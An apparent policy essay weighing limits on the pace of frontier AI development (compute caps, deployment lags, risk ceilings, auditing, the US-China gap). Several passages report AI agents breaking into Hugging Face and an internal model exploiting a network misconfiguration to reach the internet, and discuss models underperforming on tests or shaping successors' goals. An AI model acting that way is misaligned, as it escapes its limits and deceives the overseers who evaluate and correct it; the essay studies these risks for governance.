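Lorica distinguishes an AI system that makes a limited improvement from one that improves the process used to generate further improvements. Much of what developers do lies between the two. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and whether it would count if the agent also ran the experiments and selected the best results. Without a clear answer, he isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

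This objection is strong against laws that ban or suspend recursive self-improvement by name, as California's SB 11 and the narrower ban that Casar wants might do. It is much weaker against SB 27's compute cap, which limits total frontier research whether people or AI agents do it. The bill's deployment lag is a harder case, because lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a model's output had materially improved how its developer builds new models.

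Lorica would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. A medical regulator would check a diagnostic tool, for example, and a banking regulator would check a system that approves loans. This works for products, but OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they broke into Hugging Face. A model that a developer uses only to build the next model might never come before a sectoral regulator.

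He seems to recognise this, because he accepts a good deal of regulation inside the companies. He would require them to secure their training systems, watch for unauthorised activity by agents and report serious incidents, and he favours giving independent evaluators access to internal models. He notes that in September an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and that the company paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. He even calls short delays to finish safety tests "a reasonable compromise".

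Lorica doubts that long delays would teach anyone much. Some people have proposed that companies make a model public for three to nine months before using it for internal research. Lorica replies that customers may never discover what the model would do with a lab's research tools and training systems. The same could be true of Amodei's 60 to 90 days. The developer may learn little in that time unless evaluators test the model on AI research in a secure copy of the lab.

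### Government power over the pace

A government that can set the pace of AI development can also use that power to reward and punish companies. Under Amodei's plan, an agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially. If it made one company wait 300 days and its rival 60, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the reason was a real danger in the first company's model or the president's opinion of its chief executive. Trump has posted that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Anyone alarmed by that has reason to hesitate before giving his administration more discretion.

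Well-meaning officials could also use the power badly. Mowshowitz opposed this kind of bill until recently because of that risk. Lorica expects that government agencies will struggle to hire enough people who understand AI systems, and California would give the job to its disaster office, OES.

Supporters can reply that officials already influence AI companies informally, and that a statute would at least require officials to follow a procedure. Representative Trahan defended her bill this way in September. Roll Call quotes her as saying that it would put oversight in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of inside the national security apparatus.

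The risk of abuse depends largely on the kind of power a law grants. A power to block individual models is much easier to use selectively than a cap that applies the same percentage to every large developer. Bills that leave the general pace alone look milder, but they may therefore be more open to abuse. Legislators could write the percentage into the statute and give it an expiry date, but they would then have to vote again to correct a badly chosen number.

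Three of the main objections apply to any slowdown, three apply only to one that the government imposes, and one depends on how companies go about it:

| Objection | Who makes it | Does it also apply to a voluntary slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| The country should move as fast as it can, and delay loses benefits | Huang | Yes |
| The danger is overstated | Trump, Huang | Yes, though Huang would let a worried company slow down |
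| China would catch up | Trump, Johnson | Yes |
| Companies can decide for themselves | Sacks, Johnson | No |
| Recursive self-improvement is undefined | Lorica | Only if several companies have to agree on a definition |
| Existing laws on uses are enough | Lorica | No |
| Officials would misuse the power | Mowshowitz, until recently | No |

### Critics who want regulation but distrust its sponsors

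In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that AI needs regulating and that commercial competition makes it more dangerous, and he believes Amodei is sincere. But he doesn't think the head of the company winning the race should design the rules, and he reads Amodei's September plan as a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic. Amodei would have the government require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, so its rivals would have to do most of the adjusting. Amodei could also revise the proposals if they got in Anthropic's way.

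Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that supervisors are in the banks only because the government requires it and backs the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned similar salaries from Anthropic's investors would hardly be independent, while evaluators who earned a fifth as much for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron until Enron collapsed.

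Amodei answered part of this in November, when he asked for legislation under which government agencies or licensed organisations would test models. AB 1 goes further, because the state, rather than Anthropic, would assign the evaluators. Neither proposal resolves the question about pay. A state inspector on a public salary would be even easier to hire away than an employee of a well-funded non-profit. Legislators could bar inspectors from working for a developer for a few years after leaving, but that would make the job harder to fill.

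Who proposed a rule is also a poor guide to whether it is good. Karpf himself calls Amodei's three September proposals "potentially good ideas" whose details matter. His objection is about who writes those details, so it would be much weaker if a legislature took the basic idea and wrote rules that Anthropic disliked.

Congress may not be very independent of the technology industry. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, warns that both parties have a long habit of giving in to the industry's money and access, and to its threats that rules would harm the economy and national security. Haven runs the research institute Data & Society and wants much more regulation. Her warning is a reason to watch how Congress drafts a bill, but hardly a reason to prefer having no bill, which would leave the companies to set the pace.

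### What the public wants

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Half of voters in a separate September poll said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). In another survey, reported by late October, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

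The AP-NORC respondents were judging the speed of AI, and people who think it is moving too fast may disagree about what to do. One of them, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. SB 27 would do little for him soon, since it limits research and leaves companies free to sell the AI they already have. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the same poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about half said the same about promoting technological innovation. Many of these people presumably want both, and a poll that made them choose might be less encouraging for supporters of a cap.

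Democrats have claimed a mandate to regulate AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms. The evidence for this is thin. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, and few respondents in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on the issue. The public would probably accept a limit on the pace of AI development, but there is little sign that it has asked for one.

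### Congress before and after the midterms

In September 2026 Johnson and the other Republicans who ran Congress were in no hurry to regulate AI. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, wanted a "light touch" but said guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make developers guard against catastrophic risks. His deputy, John Barrasso, saw no proposal ready for a vote. By the end of the month bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said his committee could act only after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

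Congress could plausibly have passed at most a weak measure on electricity costs before the election, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). Thune, Cruz and Johnson will lose control of the agenda in January. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, has already called for slowing "the pace of development" of AI.

Democrats still need the president or many Republicans. On the morning after the vote, Hashim expected the party to have perhaps 56 seats in the Senate and up to 261 in the House. It would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of both chambers, which means about 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

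Hashim thinks a bill with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models will pass in the first months of 2027. He thinks Trump might sign it because Trump hates losing and AI companies are softening their opposition. But Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules, and according to Reuters' report in Claims Journal, any such legislation is unlikely to pass. The report also quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks legislation is more likely than most people expect. Democrats could attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, or a crisis could persuade enough Republicans to support it.

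Even Hashim's optimistic forecast includes testing and approval but no limit on pace. After the election, Democrats told Reuters about their plans for independent testing, clearer liability and protection from higher electricity bills. A federal limit on pace therefore seems unlikely while Trump is president, unless a serious incident changes his mind.

### Preemption

California can pass laws without Trump's signature, but Congress could override them. In June 2026, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released the draft Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). Some Democrats and safety advocates disliked that version because it kept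 the override. Trahan's December revision would leave stronger state laws in place.

The larger draft has little chance of becoming law in this Congress. Newsweek reported in December that nobody had formally introduced it, and bills that haven't passed lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January. In October some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill in the weeks after the election, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, but very little of that time is left.

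Preemption will probably outlast the draft. Hashim expects a 2027 bill to contain a narrower version. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has said she opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, so a strong standard might win her over. Republicans could also demand preemption in exchange for their votes or Trump's signature. A law that required tests, set no limit on speed, and overrode state laws on how companies develop models could cancel SB 27 while looking like a victory for AI safety. People who want a limit on pace therefore have reason to check the preemption clause of any federal bill before welcoming it.

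### Slow bills and fast models

Legislation is also slow compared with AI development. Thune and Klobuchar's bill builds on one that they got through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025, and 20 months later they still hadn't released the new text. Even after a bill becomes law, it can take months to come into force. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect nine months later. If the length of task that models can reliably complete keeps doubling every four months, it will have grown nearly fivefold by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, and at the same rate task length would grow about 23-fold in that time. A developer that produced a new generation of models every four to six months would build three or four in those 18 months.

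This is a bigger problem for some laws than for others. A list of dangerous capabilities can be out of date before it takes effect, but a 60-day wait would still impose the same delay in 2028, even if developers can do more in 60 days by then. Legislators can also let an agency choose the numbers. OES could presumably lower a compute cap in weeks, while the legislature might need most of a year, but this would give OES officials more of the discretion that opponents of these laws fear.

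## Whether a limit on pace can be measured and enforced

An agency that can lower a compute cap in weeks still has to check whether companies comply. Supporters of pacing have only recently started work on this problem. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. He expects politicians to try it anyway once the speed of AI progress frightens them. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a lab or two or telling chief executives that recursive self-improvement is banned.

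Leicht distinguishes three types of pacing. Input limits reduce the resources that go into AI development, especially compute. Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before going further. Speed limits restrict how much progress developers can make in a given period. He thinks lasting pacing would have to combine them in sequence.

| Type | Examples | What someone must measure | Who could check | How it fails |
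|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Research compute cap, deployment lag | What each chip is doing, and with which model | Auditors who can read the company's computing logs | Companies hide research, relabel it or move it elsewhere |
| Safety gate | Blocking a dangerous model, a ceiling on risk | How dangerous a model or a company is | Expert risk assessors | Experts disagree, and companies press for lenient answers |
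| Speed limit | A maximum rise in a capability score | What the best unreleased model can do | Testers with access to internal models | Models underperform on tests, or the score misses what matters |

Leicht says input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that they seem fairly easy to game. Danger and capability are closer to what people worry about, but nobody can count them as an auditor can count chips.

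### What a compute cap does to the pace

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers spend no more than 15% of their compute on capabilities research. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion" (the very fast progress they expect once AI systems do most AI research) by a year. The estimate assumes the cap covers any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They aren't very confident in any given detail, and they think a year is probably too short to prevent disaster unless governments use it to agree on something more durable.

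They give the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Cutting the research share to 15% would leave researchers with 23% of the compute they had. Research speed would fall by less than compute, because researchers would drop the least promising experiments first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates that 3.5 times the compute gives 1.9 times the speed. That implies that speed grows as compute raised to the power 0.51, so with 23% of the compute, research would run at about 48% of its former speed.

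How much research slows depends heavily on the exponent relating compute to research speed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute speeds up an intelligence explosion about fivefold, which implies an exponent of 0.7. With that exponent, research would run at 36% of its former speed.

Neither figure lasts, because the company keeps buying chips. If its total compute doubles every year, its research compute returns to its old level in about two years, or in about one year if the total doubles every six months. A fixed percentage sets developers back once but doesn't change the growth rate of their compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which the length of task that AI can do grows in step with compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth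 rate of task length. To make research compute double every two years instead of every year, the state would have to keep lowering the cap, from 15% to about 10.6% after one year and 7.5% after two.

A delay of about a year is plausible on these figures, but its length depends on when the intelligence explosion would otherwise have begun. With an exponent of 0.51 and compute doubling yearly, work that would have taken 17 months from the start of the cap takes about 29, a delay of a year. If the explosion was only nine months away, the delay is about eight months. This calculation leaves out the help that better models give to research, which the AI Futures Project does try to model. Still, it suggests that the delay would be shortest if the explosion is close, as the people most worried about timing believe.

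Lifting a cap could also be dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that installed compute keeps growing whatever a lab does with it. If a 15% cap on research's share of compute were lifted, a company could return to 64% overnight, multiplying its research compute by 4.3 and its research speed by two or more. A legislature that wants a cap to expire would do better to raise the percentage in steps.

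### What a waiting period does to the pace

The effect of a deployment lag depends on how fast a company produces models and how much each one helps to build the next. Suppose a developer takes 60 days to produce a model and can't start work on the next until the last is available for research. A 14-day lag lengthens the cycle to 74 days, which slows the pace to 81% of its original rate. A 90-day lag lengthens the cycle to 150 days and slows the pace to 40%.

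These figures overstate the effect, because researchers carry on with the older models. Suppose that using a model one generation old makes research 20% slower, and that using one two generations old costs another 20% of what remains. The slowdown is then much smaller:

| Wait | Pace if work stops during the wait | Pace if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 81% | 96% |
| 60 days | 50% | 83% |
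| 90 days | 40% | 77% |

The 20% figure is only an illustration. If each new model made researchers twice as fast, a wait would slow progress far more. The AI Futures Project considers it an advantage that lags do little if AI progress is gradual and a lot if it is explosive. Someone who thinks recursive self-improvement is hype could accept a lag because they would expect it to have little effect.

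The group suggests a much longer period than Amodei's 60 to 90 days. Companies could use a model for AI research only after perhaps nine months had passed since it finished training. Customers would then usually get a model before the company's researchers did, and the public would have some warning of what was coming. It would also take longer before a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to share its goals.

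With a cap, by contrast, most of the time gained comes early, while models are relatively weak. That is a drawback, because safety researchers can use the models in their work, so a month with more capable models is worth more to them. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking internal use of new models to reallocating compute. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and a co-author rate caps as similar to lags or slightly better, but would ideally have both. They think the choice is close enough that campaigners should push for whichever is more feasible.

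Caps are probably easier to enforce than lags. An auditor checking a cap has to know how much research is being done, while one checking a lag has to know which model helped with each piece of it. An engineer who asks the newest model a question about a training script breaks a strict lag while using almost no compute.

### Where the compute for safety should come from

A cap takes chips away from capabilities research but doesn't determine who gets them. A regulator could instead leave capabilities research alone and take chips for safety work from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these two sources of chips by modeling a single lab that starts with 50% of its compute on capabilities research, 5% on safety and 45% on customers. As in Gan's model of the race between labs, the critical period at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a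 75% chance of catastrophe.

The regulator in the model wants to reduce that chance under two constraints. Customers may lose only a limited amount of service, about two months' worth in the main case, and no new capability may arrive more than a year late. Taking chips from either source adds the same amount of safety research. Taking them from capabilities research also gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each more capable model arrives, but it prolongs the world's exposure to existing models and makes customers wait longer for the finished technology.

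Whether customers lose less when chips are taken from their service or from capabilities research depends on how many of the research chips they can use once the research is done. If they can use all of them at once, delaying the research hurts them a lot, so they lose less by giving up some service now. If they can't use most of them, delay hurts them little, and capabilities research should contribute as well. In the baseline case, the two losses are equal when customers end up with 63.5% of all compute.

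Taking chips from customers, and taking more of them early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same change cuts it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point. This is awkward for supporters of a compute cap, because in this case nearly all the benefit comes without slowing that research.

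The result reverses for a lab that uses more than 64% of its compute for research. For such a lab, capabilities research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it freed. (The same share appears in Larsen and Dean's example by coincidence.) Gan concludes that one frontier lab is above this threshold because its 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. But some of that 73% presumably went to safety work, safeguards and idle machines, so the lab may not be above it. If those took up 15% of all compute, as they do in Larsen and Dean's example, the research share could be as low as 58%. A regulator would need a proper breakdown of the lab's compute to use this result.

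A simple rule that fixes the safety share in advance does almost as well as one that adjusts it later, provided that safety work doesn't also make models more capable. Under a tougher rule that lets customers lose about a third of their service during the period, taking resources from capabilities research involves the smaller sacrifice in every case. The percentages all depend on the assumed starting risk and aren't forecasts. The comparison should carry over, as should the advice to do safety research early, since what researchers learn in the first month protects against every later model.

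### Safety gates and ceilings on risk

Safety gates, which restrict only work judged to be dangerous, can use capability thresholds. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers or making the research safer. Companies below the thresholds would lose nothing, which should make the proposal easier to pass. But the government would have to set each threshold correctly before any company reached it.

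The AI Futures Project's preferred long-run policy is to limit risk directly. Several outside organisations, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible disaster. The government would average these estimates and might require each company to keep that average below 1% a month.

That is far laxer than the American rule for aircraft, cited by the group, which allows at most a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together reach a 40% chance of disaster in 17 months. The group offers 1% only as an illustration and says it is highly uncertain about the real numbers. In its example, assessors put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if development continues at full speed, and estimate that a ceiling could reduce it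 to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China.

A risk ceiling is attractive because it would give companies a reason to look for safer methods as well as slower ones. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor's goals, a compute cap would not require the company to act. Under a risk ceiling, the company's assessed risk would rise sharply, and it would have to withdraw the model or add safeguards before continuing.

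Nobody knows how to measure this risk to within a factor of several. If two assessors put a company's risk at 0.5% a month and a third puts it at 3%, the average is 1.3% and the company must slow down. If a different third assessor says 1.5%, the average is 0.8% and the company can continue. Companies would work hard to influence the choice of that assessor. The evaluation group METR already publishes a report on the risks at several companies, but the report gives no numerical estimates, so a method for producing them would have to be invented first.

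A risk ceiling can also conflict with a promise not to delay AI too long. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a companion to Gan's allocation paper, is about regulators who want to promise both. If safety research is less productive than they hoped, they may have to break one of the promises. A rival country catching up would put pressure on them to relax the ceiling.

### Speed limits on capability

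A speed limit would apply to capability directly. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. A law could cap how many points the score of a company's best model, released or not, may rise each year. The limit would apply however the company made its progress, whether through better algorithms or more chips.

Companies could train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors would probably catch this by giving a model some extra training on the tested skills and checking whether its score rises sharply. A more basic difficulty is that developers don't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it. A company could therefore break the limit by accident. The regulator could then only order the company not to use the model, and the company would be tempted to use it anyway.

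Limiting only training runs also leaves researchers free to keep finding better methods. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this a "software overhang", a stock of unused improvements that a company could apply all at once when allowed to train, or that rivals could steal. This is one reason Lifland would limit experiments rather than only the large training runs that are easiest to see.

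### Keeping account of the chips

Lifland thinks almost every form of pacing, including limits that don't mention compute, needs reliable records of what a company's chips are doing. To check a waiting period, for example, an auditor must be sure that nobody is running the new model on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

Larsen and Dean call their method verified compute allocation disclosures. The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, recording who started it, which chips it used and for how long. AI systems and people then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects picked at random from those it says are not capabilities research. An outside auditor checks the figures. Larsen and Dean would start by making the disclosure part of the safety framework that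 California's SB 53 already requires, and later move it to a document that carries real liability for false statements, such as the company's financial reports.

A company could cheat either by hiding chips or by misdescribing how it uses them. Hiding many chips would be hard, because fifty thousand advanced chips draw tens of megawatts and the company has to buy or rent them from somebody. Misdescribing research is much easier, because a study of why a model ignores instructions may also teach the company how to make it more useful. Larsen and Dean concede that their basic method couldn't withstand a company determined to beat it. They think extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

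Even that error may be large. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company reporting 15% under a 15% cap could really be using 21%. Its researchers would have 40% more compute than the law allowed, and would work perhaps 19% faster. The same error would matter much less with a cap of 40%.

The AI Futures Project proposes an alternative for research that is hard to classify. Companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and about 25% on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety research. A company that secretly used its safety compute to improve its models would pay for the work and then have to share what it learned with its competitors. The auditor would mostly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging what it was for. But safety researchers might avoid experimenting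 on the company's best models, which they most need to study, for fear of giving away its secrets. The group would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% for safety research and raise it if the arrangement worked.

### Inspectors inside the company

Logs can record that a model ran for 400 hours but not whether anyone was watching it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model only just before its release. Such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo hopes to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in concluding that they are necessary, but the incident supports that conclusion.

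Bank supervision is the main precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps teams of examiners permanently assigned to the largest ones. The examiners can read internal records, and the agency can order a bank to change its practices. Banks pay for this through compulsory fees, so the money comes from the industry but no single bank can withhold it. The same arrangement would answer part of Karpf's question about who should pay evaluators. American law also bars senior examiners from working for a bank they supervised for a year after they leave the agency.

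Supervisors with on-site access can still fail. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. The supervisors had noticed many of the bank's problems but hadn't made it fix them fast enough. Evaluators at AI companies are in a weaker position because they can't order a company to make changes. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings don't much affect a company's decisions.

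GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than a hundred people, is mostly about independence. Under its conditions, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company, keep editorial control of their reports and accept no payment that depends on what they find. The signatories also want several organisations inside each company, so that one friendly evaluator can't decide the outcome. Leicht worries that quarterly reports may be too infrequent in 2027, when a company might build a new model between reports.

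Companies have so far granted less than this. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but says the arrangement doesn't give them the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Access alone wouldn't solve everything, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* But inspectors enforcing a limit on pace would have a relatively simple job, because they would need to establish how much research a company is doing and with which models, not whether the models are safe.

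### How SB 27 would hold up

SB 27, the California bill with a compute cap and a deployment lag, has several gaps that a company could exploit. Lifland and colleagues list the bill's faults even though they support it, which makes their criticism more credible.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for smaller models. Both limits cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its AI research with models just below that size. They think a newly trained small model can probably already beat the larger but older models that a lag of several months would allow. This seems doubtful if the small model's only advantage is better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year in 2025. At that rate, it would take about 22 months before a new model trained with 10^25 operations could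 match one trained today with ten times as many. Progress has probably sped up since, but it would have to be much faster to close the gap within a few months.

The exemption looks like a more serious problem if companies can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model might then gain much of the large one's skill using far fewer operations. The bill's vague restriction on using a new model's output during the wait might not prevent this. The legislature could remove the exemption, as Lifland and colleagues recommend.

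The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its compute. It counts operations, but chips differ in how much useful work they do per operation. Suppose half of a company's capacity, counted in operations, is on new chips that do twice as much useful work per operation as the old ones. If the company puts all its research on the new chips, it can report a research share of 50%, although research accounts for two thirds of the useful work. A company with only one kind of chip can't do this, so the rule is unfair as well as easy to game. The state could fix this by publishing a standard table of how much useful work each chip does per operation.

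Some companies might escape the cap by booking their research as work on smaller models, because the bill's $1 billion spending test counts only research into models above the 10^25 threshold.

Outsourcing may be harder to stop. A start-up could use a frontier developer's newest model for AI research without waiting, and none of that work would count toward the developer's cap. The developer could then buy the start-up or its data. The AI Futures Project's own proposal would make companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. That would restrict the flow of data but not of ideas, which researchers take with them when they change jobs.

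Finally, independent verification starts only in October 2028, and until then the regulator has no power to audit. The cap is due to start in April 2027. If a company's total compute doubles every year, it will be 2.8 times as large by October 2028 as it was when the cap started. A company that had honestly cut its research share from 64% to 15% would by then be using two thirds as much compute for research as it did before the cut. Most of the slowdown would therefore have to happen while the state was relying on the companies' own claims. The AI Futures Project suggests that protection for whistleblowers might be enough to police a compute limit if penalties were harsh, but SB 27 has only civil penalties.

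Legislators could fix most of these problems before a vote. Setting an earlier verification date would help more than any other single change. It might also be the hardest change to make, because auditors would have to learn to read the companies' logs within months, though they could start before any bill passes.

### A trial of the cap

The AI Futures Project wants the government and companies to try out these limits now, starting with a requirement to spend 5% to 20% of compute on safety. A trial of the cap itself would have to show whether a company would do more research without it. If a company reports 12% when the cap is 15%, the cap may not be reducing its research.

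Auditors would need about three months of verified records to learn what the company normally does before they impose the cap. If the cap constrains research, research use should sit just under the limit and researchers should wait longer for chips. Auditors would also have to watch where research could move, such as to models below 10^25 operations, rented machines, purchases of data and partnerships with start-ups. If the research share falls by 20 percentage points and spending on outside research doubles, the cap has mostly moved the research elsewhere.

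The trial should also test the auditors. A few employees, with the chief executive's permission, could run forbidden jobs and try to disguise them. If auditors found 18 of 20 jobs, the state could roughly estimate how large its fines must be, but if they found only five, the published percentages would mean little.

Whether AI progress slowed would be a poor test of the trial, because the effect of a mild cap wouldn't show up quickly. Suppose the length of task that models can complete normally doubles every four months, and a company cuts its research share from 64% to 40%. With the exponent of 0.51, its pace falls to 79% of what it was. After six months its models could handle tasks 2.3 times as long as at the start, compared with 2.8 times without the cap. The uncertainty in measurements of task length is often wider than that gap, and much of the research behind the first models finished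 during the trial would have been done before it began. A cap of 15% would leave a clearer gap, 1.6 times against 2.8, but few companies would volunteer for it.

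## Whether a national limit would hand the lead to other countries

Even if auditors could check a compute cap perfectly, it would apply only to companies within the legislature's jurisdiction. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, the most capable models would eventually come from China. The dangers Amodei describes would still arrive, somewhat later, from companies that American inspectors can't visit. The objection should therefore trouble people who fear losing control of AI as well as people who care mainly about American power.

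A simple calculation suggests that a national limit would hand the lead to China. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on research would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, while Chinese models are probably seven or eight months behind American ones. If Chinese developers carried on as before, they would reach it four or five months before the Americans. Even people who want a worldwide halt accept this reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause.

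### How far behind Chinese models are

Every frontier model since 2023 has been American, according to the Capabilities Index of the research organisation Epoch AI, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on several benchmarks in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

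Other estimates compare scores, which makes the gap look tiny. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated 6% in June, down from a range of 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state media outlet. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and scores bunch together when models get close to full marks.

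Harder tests show a wider gap between American and Chinese models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research tasks and more private questions. The best American model now scores 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, which is 28% lower. Kimi ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranks twelfth on the new one. The Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, thinks the new tests may have exposed a gap that the older ones missed. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

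Even when analysts all measure the gap in months, their estimates depend on how they compare models. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an earlier American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in June, and American models scored 148 the previous October and 153 in December. The Chinese model is eight months behind if the analyst matches it to the weaker American model and six months behind if matched to the stronger one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results and compare the lines.

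All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, but a limit on pace mostly concerns models that companies keep to themselves. Seven or eight months is a reasonable working figure, though it could easily be off by a few months either way.

### The American advantage in chips

In an October 2026 analysis for Forethought that takes the safety case for pacing as given, Parrack thinks America's lead in compute matters more to this objection than its lead in research. American developers are only a few months ahead in research, but the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. One leading American developer has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which by Parrack's conversion makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally good models.

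The American company could therefore give up a lot of research compute without falling behind. Suppose both companies start by devoting 64% of their compute to capabilities research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example. With 3.5 times its rival's compute, the American company could cut its share to 18% and still match its rival's research compute. If it used 37%, it would have twice its rival's research compute, a ratio Parrack suggests for a country that wants its lead to grow. The proposed 15% cap is slightly too low to keep pace. On Parrack's conversion, the American company's research would run about 10% slower than its rival's, and a seven-month lead would last about six years.

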